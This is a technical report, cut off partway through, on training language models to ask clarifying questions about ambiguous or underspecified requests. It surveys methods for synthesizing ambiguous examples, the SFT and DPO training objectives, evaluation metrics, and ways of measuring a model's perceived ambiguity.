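# Fine-tuning language models on synthesized ambiguous requests so that they ask for clarification

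## What ambiguous requests are and how a model is trained to ask about them

People leave things out when they make requests, and language models tend to guess the missing details. One remedy is fine-tuning, in which researchers train a finished model a little further so that it learns to reply to such requests with a question. Suitable examples are scarce in ordinary data, so researchers make them. They take or write an unclear request, attach a question that would clear it up, and train the model on the pair.

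In a simple example from *CLAM* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2022), a user asks "When did he land on the moon?", meaning the astronaut Alan Bean. Twelve men have walked on the moon. A model that replies "20 July 1969" has picked Neil Armstrong, but Bean landed four months later, on 19 November. The user may well not notice the error, because the reply gives no sign that the model chose between several people.

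### Which gaps a user can fill

In this report, a request is ambiguous if it has two or more reasonable interpretations that call for different responses. An interpretation is a complete reading of what the user wants. A clarifying question is a reply that asks the user for the information the model needs to choose an interpretation.

The words "call for different responses" matter, because almost any sentence has several readings if a linguist looks hard enough. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) cites a collection of parsed sentences in which 5% have at least 650,000 possible semantic analyses each. The paper therefore ignores any ambiguity that makes no difference to its task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. "John and Anna are married" counts as ambiguous next to "John and Anna are not a couple", since the two may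 be married to each other or to other people. For a request, the equivalent test is whether the right response depends on which reading is meant.

An underspecified request omits information that the model needs to fulfil it. For example, "Book me a flight to Lisbon" has no date, which a booking tool will usually list as a required parameter (a value it must be given before it can run). This report treats such a request as a kind of ambiguous request because each possible date gives a different complete reading. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two terms, though a question to the user can resolve either problem. It uses "ambiguity" when it is unclear which problem the user means, and "underspecification" when the problem is clear but lacks a value needed to solve it.

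A model should ask about some contradictions in a request but not others. Suppose a delivery plan mentions three trucks in one line and four in another. If the plan also lists four number plates, the model can tell that there are four trucks, and asking would waste the user's time. Otherwise, it needs to ask the user. *The First Step of Decision Making* (2026), which deals with written descriptions of optimisation problems, applies this test to errors in general. The system should ask only when the description does not uniquely support a correction.

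A model's ignorance is also different from ambiguity. "On what date did Alan Bean land on the moon?" has one interpretation, and a model that doesn't know the date would benefit from a search, but not from asking the user, who doesn't know it either. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found possible evidence of this difference when they gave ten models retrieved Wikipedia passages. Average accuracy rose from 54% to 67% on unambiguous questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones. They suggest that the ambiguous questions gained less because the passages couldn't supply the user's intent. The gains differ by only four points, so this is suggestive at best. Ignorance can also hide an ambiguity from a model. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) distinguishes what an input permits from what a particular model can realise. Perceived ambiguity (how ambiguous a request is for a particular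 model, given what it knows) depends on what the model can realise.

Context can also make a request clear. "When did he land on the moon?" is ambiguous on its own, but clear if the user's previous message was about Alan Bean. The papers call a clear request that looks ambiguous a "hard negative". A model over-asks when it asks for clarification of a request that is clear in context, and under-asks when it answers or acts on a guess when it should have asked.

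### When a question is worth asking

Suppose a request has two interpretations, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and that a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. If the model answers immediately, its best choice is the more likely interpretation, which gives an expected score of 0.6. If it asks first, it loses *c* for taking up the user's time and patience, measured on the same scale. It then scores 1 − *c* in total if the reply resolves the ambiguity. So asking is better when *c* is less than 0.4.

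Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, write the benefit side of this in general form. The value of a question *a*, given the conversation so far *h*, is

$$V(a \mid h) = \mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[\max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid h, a, o]\Big] - \max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid h]$$

where *o* is the user's reply, *y* is what the model then produces and *U* is its worth to the user. The first term is the best expected outcome after the reply, averaged over the replies the user might give. The second is the best expected outcome now. In the example they are 1 and 0.6.

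A question can therefore remove a lot of uncertainty and still be worthless. Pranav M R and colleagues imagine a user who wants a picture of a family having breakfast. The request doesn't specify the food or the wood of the table, but if the picture is to advertise furniture, the wood probably matters more. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) similarly criticize systems that keep asking until their uncertainty falls below some threshold. Their rule is to ask if and only if the expected value of asking, minus penalties for the question and the reply, exceeds the value of acting now.

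The toy example makes three assumptions that often fail. The first is that a wrong answer scores 0. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which describes how OpenAI's models should behave, gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". If that mistake scores −10 and has a 5% chance of happening, the expected score for acting at once is 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45. Asking first is then better as long as the penalty for asking is below 0.55, even though the model has a 95% chance of being right without asking.

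The example also assumes that the first answer is final. If the user can correct a wrong guess at a penalty of *k*, guessing is worth 0.6 + 0.4(1 − *k*), or 1 − 0.4*k*, and asking is better only when *c* is below 0.4*k*. When correcting a guess is no more trouble for the user than answering a question, guessing first is better. In a question-answering task where users could correct the assistant, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that their system often gained nothing by asking instead of acting and taking the correction.

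The calculation also assumes that the model always gets the answer right after the user replies. In *LHAW (2026)*, which removes information from long tasks for software agents, a tool for asking the user recovered much of the lost performance but generally not all of it. If the model is right only 90% of the time after a reply, the largest penalty at which a question is still worth asking falls from 0.4 to 0.3.

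### CLAM: asking without training

The first systems of this kind for large language models relied on prompts. Kuhn and colleagues used them to get selective clarification from GPT-3 models without changing the models' weights, meaning that the model asks about ambiguous questions and answers the rest directly. They showed the model a few questions labeled as ambiguous or not, followed by the new question, and used the probability of "True" as the next word as an ambiguity score. If the question scored as ambiguous, a second prompt had the model write a clarifying question. Another language model, given the original, clear question, then played the user. Later work relies heavily on such simulated users, which are models or scripts that are given the intended interpretation and answer clarifying questions.

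Ambiguous TriviaQA, built for testing, contains 200 pairs of questions derived from TriviaQA. Each pair has a clear question and an ambiguous version of it, made either by replacing a name or noun with a pronoun ("Where in England was Dame Judi Dench born?" became "Where in England was she born?") or by making a noun phrase more general (Europe's largest silk producer became Europe's largest producer). Each pair also comes with a known answer.

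A correct answer earned 1 point, or 0.8 if the model had first asked for clarification of a clear question. On this scale, the stronger of two GPT-3 models scored 34.25% by default and 37.5% when instructed to ask if a question was ambiguous. It scored 48.25% when forced to ask every time and 54.4% with CLAM, which asks selectively. Without the penalty, always asking scored 53.5% and CLAM 54.75%, so most of CLAM's advantage over always asking came from the penalty for unnecessary questions.

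A weakness of the pronoun recipe is that a system could do well on its pairs by spotting pronouns that have no antecedent. A "she" with no antecedent is a surface cue, a feature of wording or format that tends to appear with the "ask" label in the data but does not itself make a request ambiguous.

Kuhn and colleagues also mention that Krasheninnikov and colleagues fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 that same year on conversations with clarifying questions. Accuracy on ambiguous questions rose slightly, but 44.5% of the inputs the model treated as clear were ambiguous.

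### Why ordinary training favours guessing

CLAM worked because the models could already distinguish many ambiguous questions from clear ones when prompted to, but they rarely asked for clarification. Su and Cardie report the same gap in later models. Kuhn and colleagues conjectured that the training data contained few dialogues with clarifying questions.

Instruction tuning, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, mostly pairs a request with an immediate answer. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) found that only 11.83% of samples in UltraChat, a common dataset for this stage, contained any question from the assistant, including follow-up questions that clarify nothing. In UltraFeedback, a dataset of better and worse replies, questions were also less common in the preferred replies (13.77%) than in the rejected ones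 (18.35%).

The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on both datasets and had it play the supporter in emotional-support conversations. Training on UltraChat made no measurable difference to how closely the placement of its clarifications matched that of human supporters. The match worsened as training on UltraFeedback continued. The model clarified in fewer than 1% of turns after either stage, compared with about 3% for humans, so the evidence on clarification specifically rests on few cases and is weaker than the dataset counts.

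### The two training objectives

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes given target replies more probable. The trainer supplies a request *x* and a reply *y*, and adjusts the model's parameters θ so that each token (word or piece of a word) of *y* becomes more likely given what precedes it. The quantity to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\;\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

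where *D* is the training set and π with subscript θ is the probability that the model assigns. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models to Explicitly Handle Ambiguity*, train with this loss for question answering. *Can Code Language Models Learn Clarification-Seeking Behaviors? (2025)* does so for programming. Neither alters the formula for the purpose. When the request is ambiguous, *y* is a clarifying question, and that is all.

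How often the model learns to ask depends on the training data. Suppose the model cannot tell a group of requests apart, and a share *q* of them have a question as the target. If the model asks with probability *p*, the loss for choosing between asking and answering is −*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*), which is smallest at *p* = *q*. With *q* at 5%, the model learns to ask one time in twenty, or never if it always outputs its likeliest reply. Adding more clarifying examples raises *q* for the whole group, including clear requests, unless the model finds something that separates the ambiguous ones, which can be a surface cue just as well as the ambiguity itself.

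Preference learning uses pairs of replies to the same request, with one marked as better. For the moon question, "Which astronaut do you mean?" might be the better reply and "20 July 1969" the worse. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced the version that most often appears in this literature, DPO. It raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one, and measures both changes against a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. For any reply *y*, the change is

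$$s(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

and the loss, averaged over the pairs, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(s(y_w) - s(y_l))\big)\Big]$$

The better reply is *y* with subscript *w*, the worse is *y* with subscript *l*, "ref" marks the frozen copy, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. The constant β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the frozen copy. At the start, the model and the copy assign the same probabilities, so *s* is zero for both replies and the loss is log 2, about 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the question and halves that of the guess, then with β at 0.1 the loss falls to about 0.626. Training makes the largest updates on pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order.

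The two objectives usually come in sequence. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions (2024)* starts with SFT on clarifying replies and continues with preference pairs. When asking and answering tie, the pairs favor the direct answer to discourage needless questions. That risk appeared in *It Depends (2025)*, where the model's replies shifted towards clarification and hedging in all five languages tested after DPO. The paper recommends adding more examples that reward a direct answer.

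That run used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which reduces the resources needed for training and works with either loss. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze the original weights and train a small correction that is added to them. A weight matrix *W* with *d* rows and *k* columns becomes *W* + *BA*, where *B* is *d* by *r*, *A* is *r* by *k*, and the rank *r* is small. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, the number of trainable parameters drops from about 16.8 million to 65,536, or 0.4% of the original number. *B* starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000. Reductions like this make clarification training feasible for university groups.

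### Five outcomes, and how to score them

Kim and colleagues sort replies into five outcomes. The counts below are invented. They describe two models that each receive 200 ambiguous and 800 clear requests.

| Outcome | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request, model asks | 180 | 160 |
| Ambiguous request, model does anything else | 20 | 40 |
| Clear request, right answer | 320 | 600 |
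| Clear request, wrong answer | 80 | 160 |
| Clear request, needless question | 400 | 40 |

Model A asks for clarification on 90% of ambiguous requests, compared with 80% for the other model. But it also asks about half of all clear requests, which few people would put up with for long. The share of ambiguous requests a model asks about doesn't account for these unnecessary questions, so a model that asked every time would score 100%.

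That share is the recall of asking. Precision is the share of the model's questions that concerned an ambiguous request, which was 180 of 580 (31%) for A and 160 of 200 (80%) for B. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is closer to the lower of the two. It is 0.46 for A and 0.80 for B. Kim and colleagues also compute an F1 for answering. Its precision is the share of correct answers among all replies that were not questions, and its recall is the share of clear requests answered correctly. This F1 is 0.52 for A and 0.75 for B.

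Precision also depends on how common ambiguous requests are in the test. Suppose B still asks about 80% of ambiguous requests and 5% of clear ones, but only 2% of requests are ambiguous. About three out of four of its questions are then needless. Test sets tend to have a much higher share of ambiguous requests. In the sample that Su and Cardie drew from the dataset AmbigQA, 575 of 1,000 questions were labeled ambiguous.

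Real systems differ in the same way as A and B. *CLEAT (2026)* compares several methods on a mix of vague and fully specified instructions, and finds that methods that ask about the vague ones at similar rates can differ substantially in how often they correctly judge whether to ask. Kim and colleagues directly measure the damage done by training, as the share of clear questions that a model answered correctly before fine-tuning but responded to with an unnecessary question afterwards.

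None of these scores depends on what the model asked. Kim and colleagues trained one version of their model on stock requests for clarification, picked at random from a list, and another on questions about the specific ambiguity in each request. The version trained on stock requests generally scored higher.

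## Turning clear requests into ambiguous ones

When researchers find an ambiguous request in a chat log, they usually can't tell what the user meant, so they don't know which question would have helped, how the user would have replied, or which final answer would have been right. They avoid this problem by starting with a clear request and making it ambiguous. For example, they might cut "for four" from "Book a table for four at Luigi's on Friday at 7 pm". The right question is then "For how many people?", the simulated user replies "Four", and the correct booking is the one described in the original request.

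*A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) describes this as inverse slot-filling. Ordinary language-understanding software reads a sentence and fills in a form. The researchers instead start from the completed form and remove or blur one entry in the sentence, while keeping its value on file. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) does the same for programming problems and takes each of the user's answers from the deleted text. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) did not test software agents on bug reports that people had left vague because, without a verified complete version, they could not have told whether an agent did better because it had filled the gap or for some other reason.

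### Five edits to one request

| Edit | The request becomes | What is missing | Trace in the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a detail | "Book a table at Luigi's on Friday at 7 pm" | The number of people | A shorter request, sometimes with an odd sentence where the detail was |
| Use a vaguer word | "Book a table for a few of us at Luigi's on Friday at 7 pm" | The exact number | Words like "a few", "some" or "near" |
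| Give a reference two targets | "Book a table for four there on Friday at 7 pm", after the user has mentioned both Luigi's and Rosa's | Which restaurant | "There", "it" or "she", or no trace if only the context changes |
| Widen a term | "Book a table for four at a restaurant on Friday at 7 pm" | Which restaurant | A general noun in place of a name |
| Insert a contradiction | "Book a table for four at Luigi's on Friday at 7 pm. All six of us will be there." | Which number is right | A longer request with two values for the same thing |

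Any of these traces can become a surface cue, and some are easy to spot. *LHAW* applies three edits to an office task that requires sky-blue header cells and horizontally centered values. Deletion produces the instruction "Make sure all cell values are in their cells", which nobody would write. The vaguer version uses the phrase "a specific shade of blue", which makes it almost explicit that a value is missing. The third version uses generic phrases, such as "suitably aligned" for the values.

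The type of edit also affects how often agents succeed. When the agent could not ask for help, it completed 30% of the tasks with deleted details at least once in three attempts, but only 19% of those with vaguer wording. *LHAW* suggests that agents guess confidently at the meaning of a phrase like "the file", but may notice when a detail is missing entirely.

Replacing a preposition with a vaguer one can make a clear request ambiguous. *Beyond Single Models* (2025) changes "on the yellow bowl" to "near the yellow bowl" in instructions for moving colored blocks. Since the rest of the instruction stays the same, a short list of prepositions might be enough to tell the ambiguous instructions from the clear ones.

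*Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts* (2026) widens a term by replacing it with its hypernym, a more general word, such as "restaurant" for "pizzeria". This can make a request broader without making it ambiguous, since someone who asks for "a restaurant" may be happy with any restaurant.

Contradictions are unusual because the trace left by the edit is the fault itself. A model that detects both "four" and "six" in a request has found what it needs to ask about, unless something else in the request settles the number.

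A clear request can become ambiguous without any change to its wording if it could now refer to a second item. In *When to Ask, When to Answer*, Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026) use shopping dialogues in which a customer might ask about "that jacket" when several are in view. Only 162 of their 11,082 real training examples need three questions. They made another 18,600 examples by keeping the dialogue the same and changing which items the customer could mean and which one the customer did mean. When these were added to the SFT data, accuracy on test examples that need at least two questions rose from 71% to 88%.

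They then trained a simple classifier on word and word-pair counts to distinguish the synthetic examples from real ambiguous ones. It scored between 0.59 and 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.50 to 0.57 when distinguishing two random halves of the real examples. Part of the difference it detected came from the choice of dialogues. Requests tend to be vaguer when the list of possible items is long, so only 35% of the synthetic examples name a type, color or pattern, compared with 53% of the real ones.

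This comparison leaves out the difference between ambiguous and clear requests, where a surface cue would do the most harm. In this dataset, a clear request always comes with a list of exactly one item, so a model can decide whether to ask by checking for a second item. This probably explains why 150 training examples were enough for an F1 of 0.97 on asking.

### Checking the rewrites

Language models now do much of the rewriting. *Drift-Bench* (2026) prompts the model to write a natural-sounding flawed instruction that an agent can carry out only after clarification. Some rewrites fail because they still contain enough information to act on, and others because they become clear requests for something else. *LHAW* gives the example of a request for all users aged 18 to 34, which becomes a clear request for all users when the ages are removed.

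The easiest check to run measures how similar the rewrite is to the original. Vijayvargiya and colleagues calculated that their shortened bug reports kept, on average, 18% of the original words and 8.5% of the named entities. A filter on such a score can remove rewrites that barely changed or that lost nearly everything, but the score doesn't measure which words matter. Cutting either "for four" or "Book a" from the restaurant request leaves ten of its twelve words. The request is still clear without "Book a", but without "for four" the model has to ask how many people are coming.

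Rules can catch some failures. Khebour and Krishnaswamy discard a synthesized example if the customer names a color that one of the remaining items lacks, because that item can no longer be the target.

A second model can also judge what a missing detail would do. In *LHAW*, a model rates each detail on how much damage a wrong value would cause and on how easily an agent could guess the right one. Both ratings are 0, 0.5 or 1, and the priority for removal is

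$$\text{priority} = \text{criticality} \times (1 - \text{guessability})$$

If the agent must be told the name of an output file, that name scores 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. An equally critical input file scores only 0.5 if the agent might find it by listing the folder.

These ratings are only a model's judgments, so the researchers also ran agents on the rewritten tasks. Of 233 rewrites made by deletion, the agent always failed on 146 and had mixed results on 54. It reliably succeeded on 15 despite the missing detail, and another 18 had turned into new, clear tasks. So at least 33 of the 233 (14%) did not need a question. The true figure could be higher, because some of the 146 may simply be hard. The model used in these trials fully solved only 69% of the original tasks in three attempts.

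Human review is slower but catches problems that the other checks miss. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, rewrote queries for deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports. Two of the authors each checked half of the rewrites. They revised 6% to sound more natural and 8% because the technical terms were not properly obscured. Each rewrite had only one reader, so agreement between readers could not be measured. *ClarEval* (2026) also has people verify its rewritten programming tasks, and in *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026) manual review caught generated questions that had already been answered earlier in the conversation.

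Without these checks, mislabeled rewrites can teach the model to ask for clarification on clear requests. Suppose researchers make 1,000 rewrites and label them all "ask", but 140 are still answerable, matching the 14% from the agent trials. They add 1,000 clear requests labeled "answer". Suppose also that the model learns to recognize the 860 truly ambiguous requests but can't tell the other 140 from the clear ones, since they are clear too. Of the 1,140 clear requests, 140, or 12%, then have a question as the target, so SFT pushes the model to ask for clarification on about 12% of clear requests.

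With only 250 clear requests in the data, the share is 140 of 390, or 36%. A check that removes 112 of the bad rewrites and, by mistake, 86 of the good ones lowers the share to 28 of 278, or 10%, which is worth losing the 86 good examples.

If the bad rewrites carry traces of editing, the model can also fit their labels by asking whenever the wording looks edited. Wrong labels distort test scores too. On a test set made of these 1,000 rewrites, a model that handles every request correctly gets 86% recall, while a model that always asks gets 100%.

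### Tasks that start out vague

Qian, He and colleagues (2024), in *Tell Me More!*, started with some tasks written by people and had GPT-4 write more, rather than making clear tasks vague. Annotators then marked each task as vague or clear, using GPT-4's suggestions as a reference. For the vague tasks, they also listed the missing details, rated the importance of each from 1 to 3, and gave some possible answers. For instance, "Locate the best yoga class in my city" doesn't name the city (importance 3) or define "best" (importance 2). The resulting benchmark, IN3 (Intention-in-Interaction), has 1,261 training tasks, 1,012 of them vague, and 108 test tasks.

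These tasks had no real users, so GPT-4 had to make up the user's intentions. One copy played the user, sometimes terse and sometimes talkative. Another played the assistant and was given the annotators' list of missing details. The assistant asked one question at a time, offered options, and finished by writing out the complete goal. Clear tasks had no conversation, and the target was a judgment that the task was clear, followed by a summary. Qian and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on these records to produce Mistral-Interact.

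In the evaluation, people talked to each model about the test tasks. Mistral-Interact correctly judged whether a task was vague 85% of the time, compared with 82% for GPT-4 and 49% for Mistral's own instruction-tuned model. But 95 of the 108 test tasks are vague, so a model that called every task vague would have scored 88%. The 13 clear tasks are too few to estimate well how often a model asks for clarification it doesn't need.

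Training had a more obvious effect on how the model asked than on what it asked about. Mistral-Interact asked 1.3 questions per turn, compared with 2.8 for the instruction-tuned Mistral, and offered options for 84% of the details it asked about, compared with 42%. The simulated assistant had been told to show these habits. Mistral-Interact asked about 72% of the most important missing details, compared with 68% for the instruction-tuned Mistral and 75% for GPT-4. It asked about the highest share of moderately important details of the three.

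Qian and colleagues also gave a GPT-4 agent ten of the tasks, each in a vague and a clarified version. Users judged 22% of the agent's subtasks unnecessary when it worked from the vague version and 2% when it worked from the clarified one. A gap was to be expected, because users judged both against the clarified goal, which the agent had seen only in the clarified version. Mistral-Interact had correctly called all ten tasks vague, so the experiment could not measure any harm from needless questions.

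### An early test with a control group

*Tell Me More!* has no comparison model trained on similar records of clear tasks only, so it can't show how much the vague tasks contributed. Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) had run such a comparison for a different skill in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*. They gave models sentences labeled X or Y and asked for the label of the next sentence. Each sentence had two features that might explain its label. For example, "The duck is in the canyon" mentions an animal and an outdoor location. After one or two examples, either feature could determine the label, and further examples gradually show which one does.

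They fine-tuned GPT-3 on 272 such prompts from four tasks and tested it on two others, whose features had not appeared in training. They repeated this for three different splits of the six tasks. They also fine-tuned a control model on similar prompts, but only one of the two features varied within each prompt, so there was nothing to disambiguate. Fine-tuning on the ambiguous prompts brought GPT-3 up to the level of a later version that OpenAI had trained with human feedback, while fine-tuning on the control prompts produced no improvement.

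So the effect came from the ambiguity in the data rather than from practice with the format. But the correct output was always X or Y. The model learned to resolve ambiguity from evidence in the prompt, and had no chance to learn to ask when that evidence was insufficient. Using the prompt is enough for "Book a table there" if the conversation has mentioned only Luigi's, but if Rosa's has also come up, the model needs to ask which restaurant the user means.

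### How people's own vague requests differ

To learn what people leave out of their requests, Wen and colleagues collected two weeks of queries that three junior researchers sent to a deep research agent. They looked at 203 conversations in which the user reworded the first query after seeing an answer. In 176 of them, the final query contained information that the first lacked. Of those 176 first queries, 45% left out the scope, such as a period or a place, 37% left out a precise term, and 33% left out a preference about the answer.

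They designed their rewrites to match these omissions, then gave GPT-4o pairs of one real and one rewritten query and asked it to pick the machine-made one. It was right 58% of the time in one run and 54% in another, close to chance. That is encouraging, but a classifier trained on both kinds of query might do better, and three users in technical fields are a narrow sample.

This test doesn't cover users who don't know the technical terms that the rewrites remove. One rewrite, for example, replaces "non-aspirin NSAIDs" with "pain relievers". A real person who writes "pain relievers" may not know the technical term and so may be unable to answer a question about the class of drug, whereas a simulated user can always get the answer from the original query.

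Bug reports show a larger gap between real and synthesized requests. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared their shortened reports with real ones that annotators had judged underspecified. The real reports contained more code, error messages, links and half-finished sentences. A detailed report can still lack an essential fact, and a model trained on the bare versions might not ask for it. Some real reports are just as bare, however, including one that consists of a single sentence requesting a printing feature.

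People also write less neatly than the models that imitate them. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) compares 1,000 real queries to a working search-and-answer system with synthetic ones. Only 21% of the real queries were well-formed sentences, and their median length was about five words, compared with 14 for the synthetic conversational questions. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) likewise finds that real users often type a single phrase. Although neither study is about clarification, both are relevant to the rewriting prompts, which tend to demand natural, grammatical text and so are unlikely to produce a request like "luigis friday".

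People also don't ask about every ambiguity they meet. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, studied 100 dialogues from a building task in the video game Minecraft. An "architect" who can see the target structure gives instructions to a "builder" who can't. The dialogues contain 182 clarification questions and 40 references with two or more possible targets, but the authors found only one case where such a reference was close to the subject of a later question.

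Many of these references were harmless. When the architect says "that's perfect", the builder doesn't need to know exactly what "that" covers. In other cases the builder guessed, placed the blocks and asked "like that?". This sometimes went wrong, as when a builder misunderstood "the previous one" and had to redo the work. When people did ask for clarification, they mostly asked about missing properties of the task, such as "what color blocks?"

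Some of the language models asked about ambiguous references more often than the human builders did. Of the 16 such references to objects in the scene, the builders asked about none and Llama 3.3 70B asked about five. The difference may be partly due to the prompt, which required the models to include a question if an instruction was potentially unclear.

Guessing makes sense in a game where blocks are easy to move and the architect is watching, but the results still matter when choosing which edits to make. Deleting a color or a quantity leaves a gap that these builders did ask about, whereas an ambiguous "that" or "there" often leaves one they would have ignored or settled by trying something. If a dataset labels every such reference "ask", the model may learn to interrupt more often than a human partner would.

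## Labelling requests by the model's own uncertainty

When researchers delete a detail from a request, they usually label the result "ask" for every model they train on it. Kim and colleagues argue that for factual questions the right label also depends on the model. Their example is a question that mentions "the national championship". It has two interpretations for a model that has learned about national championships in both tennis and golf, but a model that has learned about only one of them can't tell the question from a clear one.

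Training the second model to ask about this question could therefore make it ask for clarification too often. To avoid this, researchers can label a question "ask" only if it is ambiguous for the model being trained. Assigning such labels requires a way to measure this perceived ambiguity.

### Counting different answers

One simple measurement is to put the same question to a model several times and see whether the answers agree. Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, did this with PaLM, a large language model from Google. They separate uncertainty about what a question means from uncertainty about the answer once the meaning is settled. If *d* stands for an interpretation, the probability that the model gives answer *a* to question *q* is

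$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_d P(a \mid d)\,P(d \mid q)$$

An ambiguous question spreads out the second factor, and ignorance spreads out the first. Sampled answers reveal only the left side of the equation.

Two scores measure the model's uncertainty about each question, both computed from ten sampled answers. Repetition is the share of samples that match the answer the model gives with randomness turned off. The diversity score is 1 minus the number of different answers divided by ten, so a high score means little diversity. For example, if the answer with randomness turned off is "20 July 1969", seven samples match it, and the other three differ from it and from each other, repetition is 0.7 and the diversity score is 0.6.

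Repetition was a good guide to when PaLM should answer. The researchers tested it on AmbigQA, a set of Google queries for which annotators wrote out the different interpretations. PaLM could answer 26% of the questions at 80% accuracy if it chose those with the highest repetition, compared with 17% if it chose them by the probability of its answer. But an answer counted as correct if it fitted any interpretation, so these figures don't show how often PaLM gave the answer the user wanted. None of the scores detected ambiguity well. The best classified 58% of questions correctly, compared with 53% for calling every question ambiguous.

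Ignorance can also make a model's answers disagree. A model that doesn't know when Alan Bean landed on the moon may give several dates in ten tries, though the question has one interpretation. The opposite error happens when a model has a strong default. Kim and colleagues asked three untrained models "When did the revolution begin?" Llama 2 7B gave 1917, Mistral 7B gave 1789 and Llama 2 13B gave 1775. If a model gives the same date every time, its answers agree perfectly even though the question is obviously ambiguous.

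A question can also have different answers that are all true. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, compare "What is the capital of Georgia?" with "Where is the Colosseum?" The capital is Tbilisi if Georgia means the country and Atlanta if it means the US state. Rome, Italy and Europe are all correct answers to the Colosseum question, however, without any change in what the question means. The researchers therefore call a question ambiguous only if its valid answers can't all be true under a single interpretation. By this definition, 206 AmbigQA questions that earlier methods flagged as ambiguous are clear.

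Cole and colleagues suspect that almost every question is somewhat ambiguous outside its original context. Someone who asks "Where is the world cup going to be?" normally wants to know the country, but a fan who lives in the host country may want to know the cities. They conclude that ambiguity depends on the interpreter as well as the question.

Sampling is still popular. Code researchers compare sampled programs in a similar way, and some later methods use a model's uncertainty as a training reward.

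### Splitting the uncertainty in two

A better test is whether the disagreement goes away once the question is clear. In *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a language model writes several clarifications of a question. For "Who is the president of this country?", one clarification might be that "this country" means the United States. A model then answers each clarified version several times, and the method pools all the answers.

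They measure uncertainty as entropy, written *H*. It is 0 if every answer is the same and 1 bit if two answers are equally likely. With *X* as the question, *C* as the clarification and *Y* as the answer, the total splits into two parts:

$$H(Y \mid X) = I(Y; C \mid X) + \mathbb{E}_{C}\big[H(Y \mid X, C)\big]$$

The last term is the average uncertainty that remains in the answers once the question has been clarified. Hou and colleagues treat it as a rough estimate of the model's lack of knowledge. The middle term, mutual information, measures how much the answers depend on which clarification the model received, and it serves as the ambiguity score.

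In this example, "he" in "When did he land on the moon?" is equally likely to mean Armstrong or Bean. In each row of this table, the pooled answers split 50/50 between 20 July and 19 November 1969, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit.

| What the clarification does | Answers for Armstrong | Answers for Bean | Within | Between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settles the answer | All July | All November | 0 bits | 1 bit |
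| Settles nothing | Half July, half November | Half July, half November | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Mostly settles it | 90% July, 10% November | 10% July, 90% November | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |

Counting the pooled answers can't distinguish these cases. In the first, the model should ask which astronaut the user means. In the second, it has both dates but can't match them to the astronauts, so the user's reply would not help it answer.

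Hou and colleagues tested the split on 200 AmbigQA questions, with GPT-3.5 answering and GPT-4 writing the clarifications. They scored each measure by how often it ranked a random ambiguous question above a random clear one, where 50% is chance. The between part scored 71.7%, compared with 54.9% for the entropy of ordinary sampled answers. It reached 89.8% with interpretations written by people, so better clarifications would probably help a lot. But that figure may be too high, because AmbigQA's annotators wrote interpretations only after deciding that a question was ambiguous.

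The between part is too small if the clarifications leave out an interpretation, and too large if they change the question. AmbigQA itself contains clarifications that change the question. For "Who has the highest number of likes on Instagram?", the annotators' rewrites ask about 2015, 2016 and 2017. The answers may well differ, but the original question was about the present. In the test with GPT-4's clarifications, the between part averaged 0.28 for clear questions, well below the 0.67 for ambiguous ones but also well above zero.

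The method also takes a lot of compute, since ten answers to each of five clarifications make fifty answers for a single question. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026) changes the question without paraphrasing it, since a paraphrase can remove the signs of ambiguity. This approach separated ambiguous from clear questions better than sampling answers or comparing paraphrases did. One version needs access to the model's internals, and the other relies on hand-written rules for English.

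### Alignment with Perceived Ambiguity

Kim and colleagues derived training labels from a measurement that requires less compute. Their method, Alignment with Perceived Ambiguity (APA), has four stages and starts from AmbigQA's 10,036 training questions.

In the first stage, the model answers every question as a test of what it can already do. The clear questions it gets right go into one group, and every question it gets wrong goes into another. Models almost never ask for clarification before fine-tuning, so the second group contains nearly all the ambiguous questions, as well as the clear ones the model can't answer.

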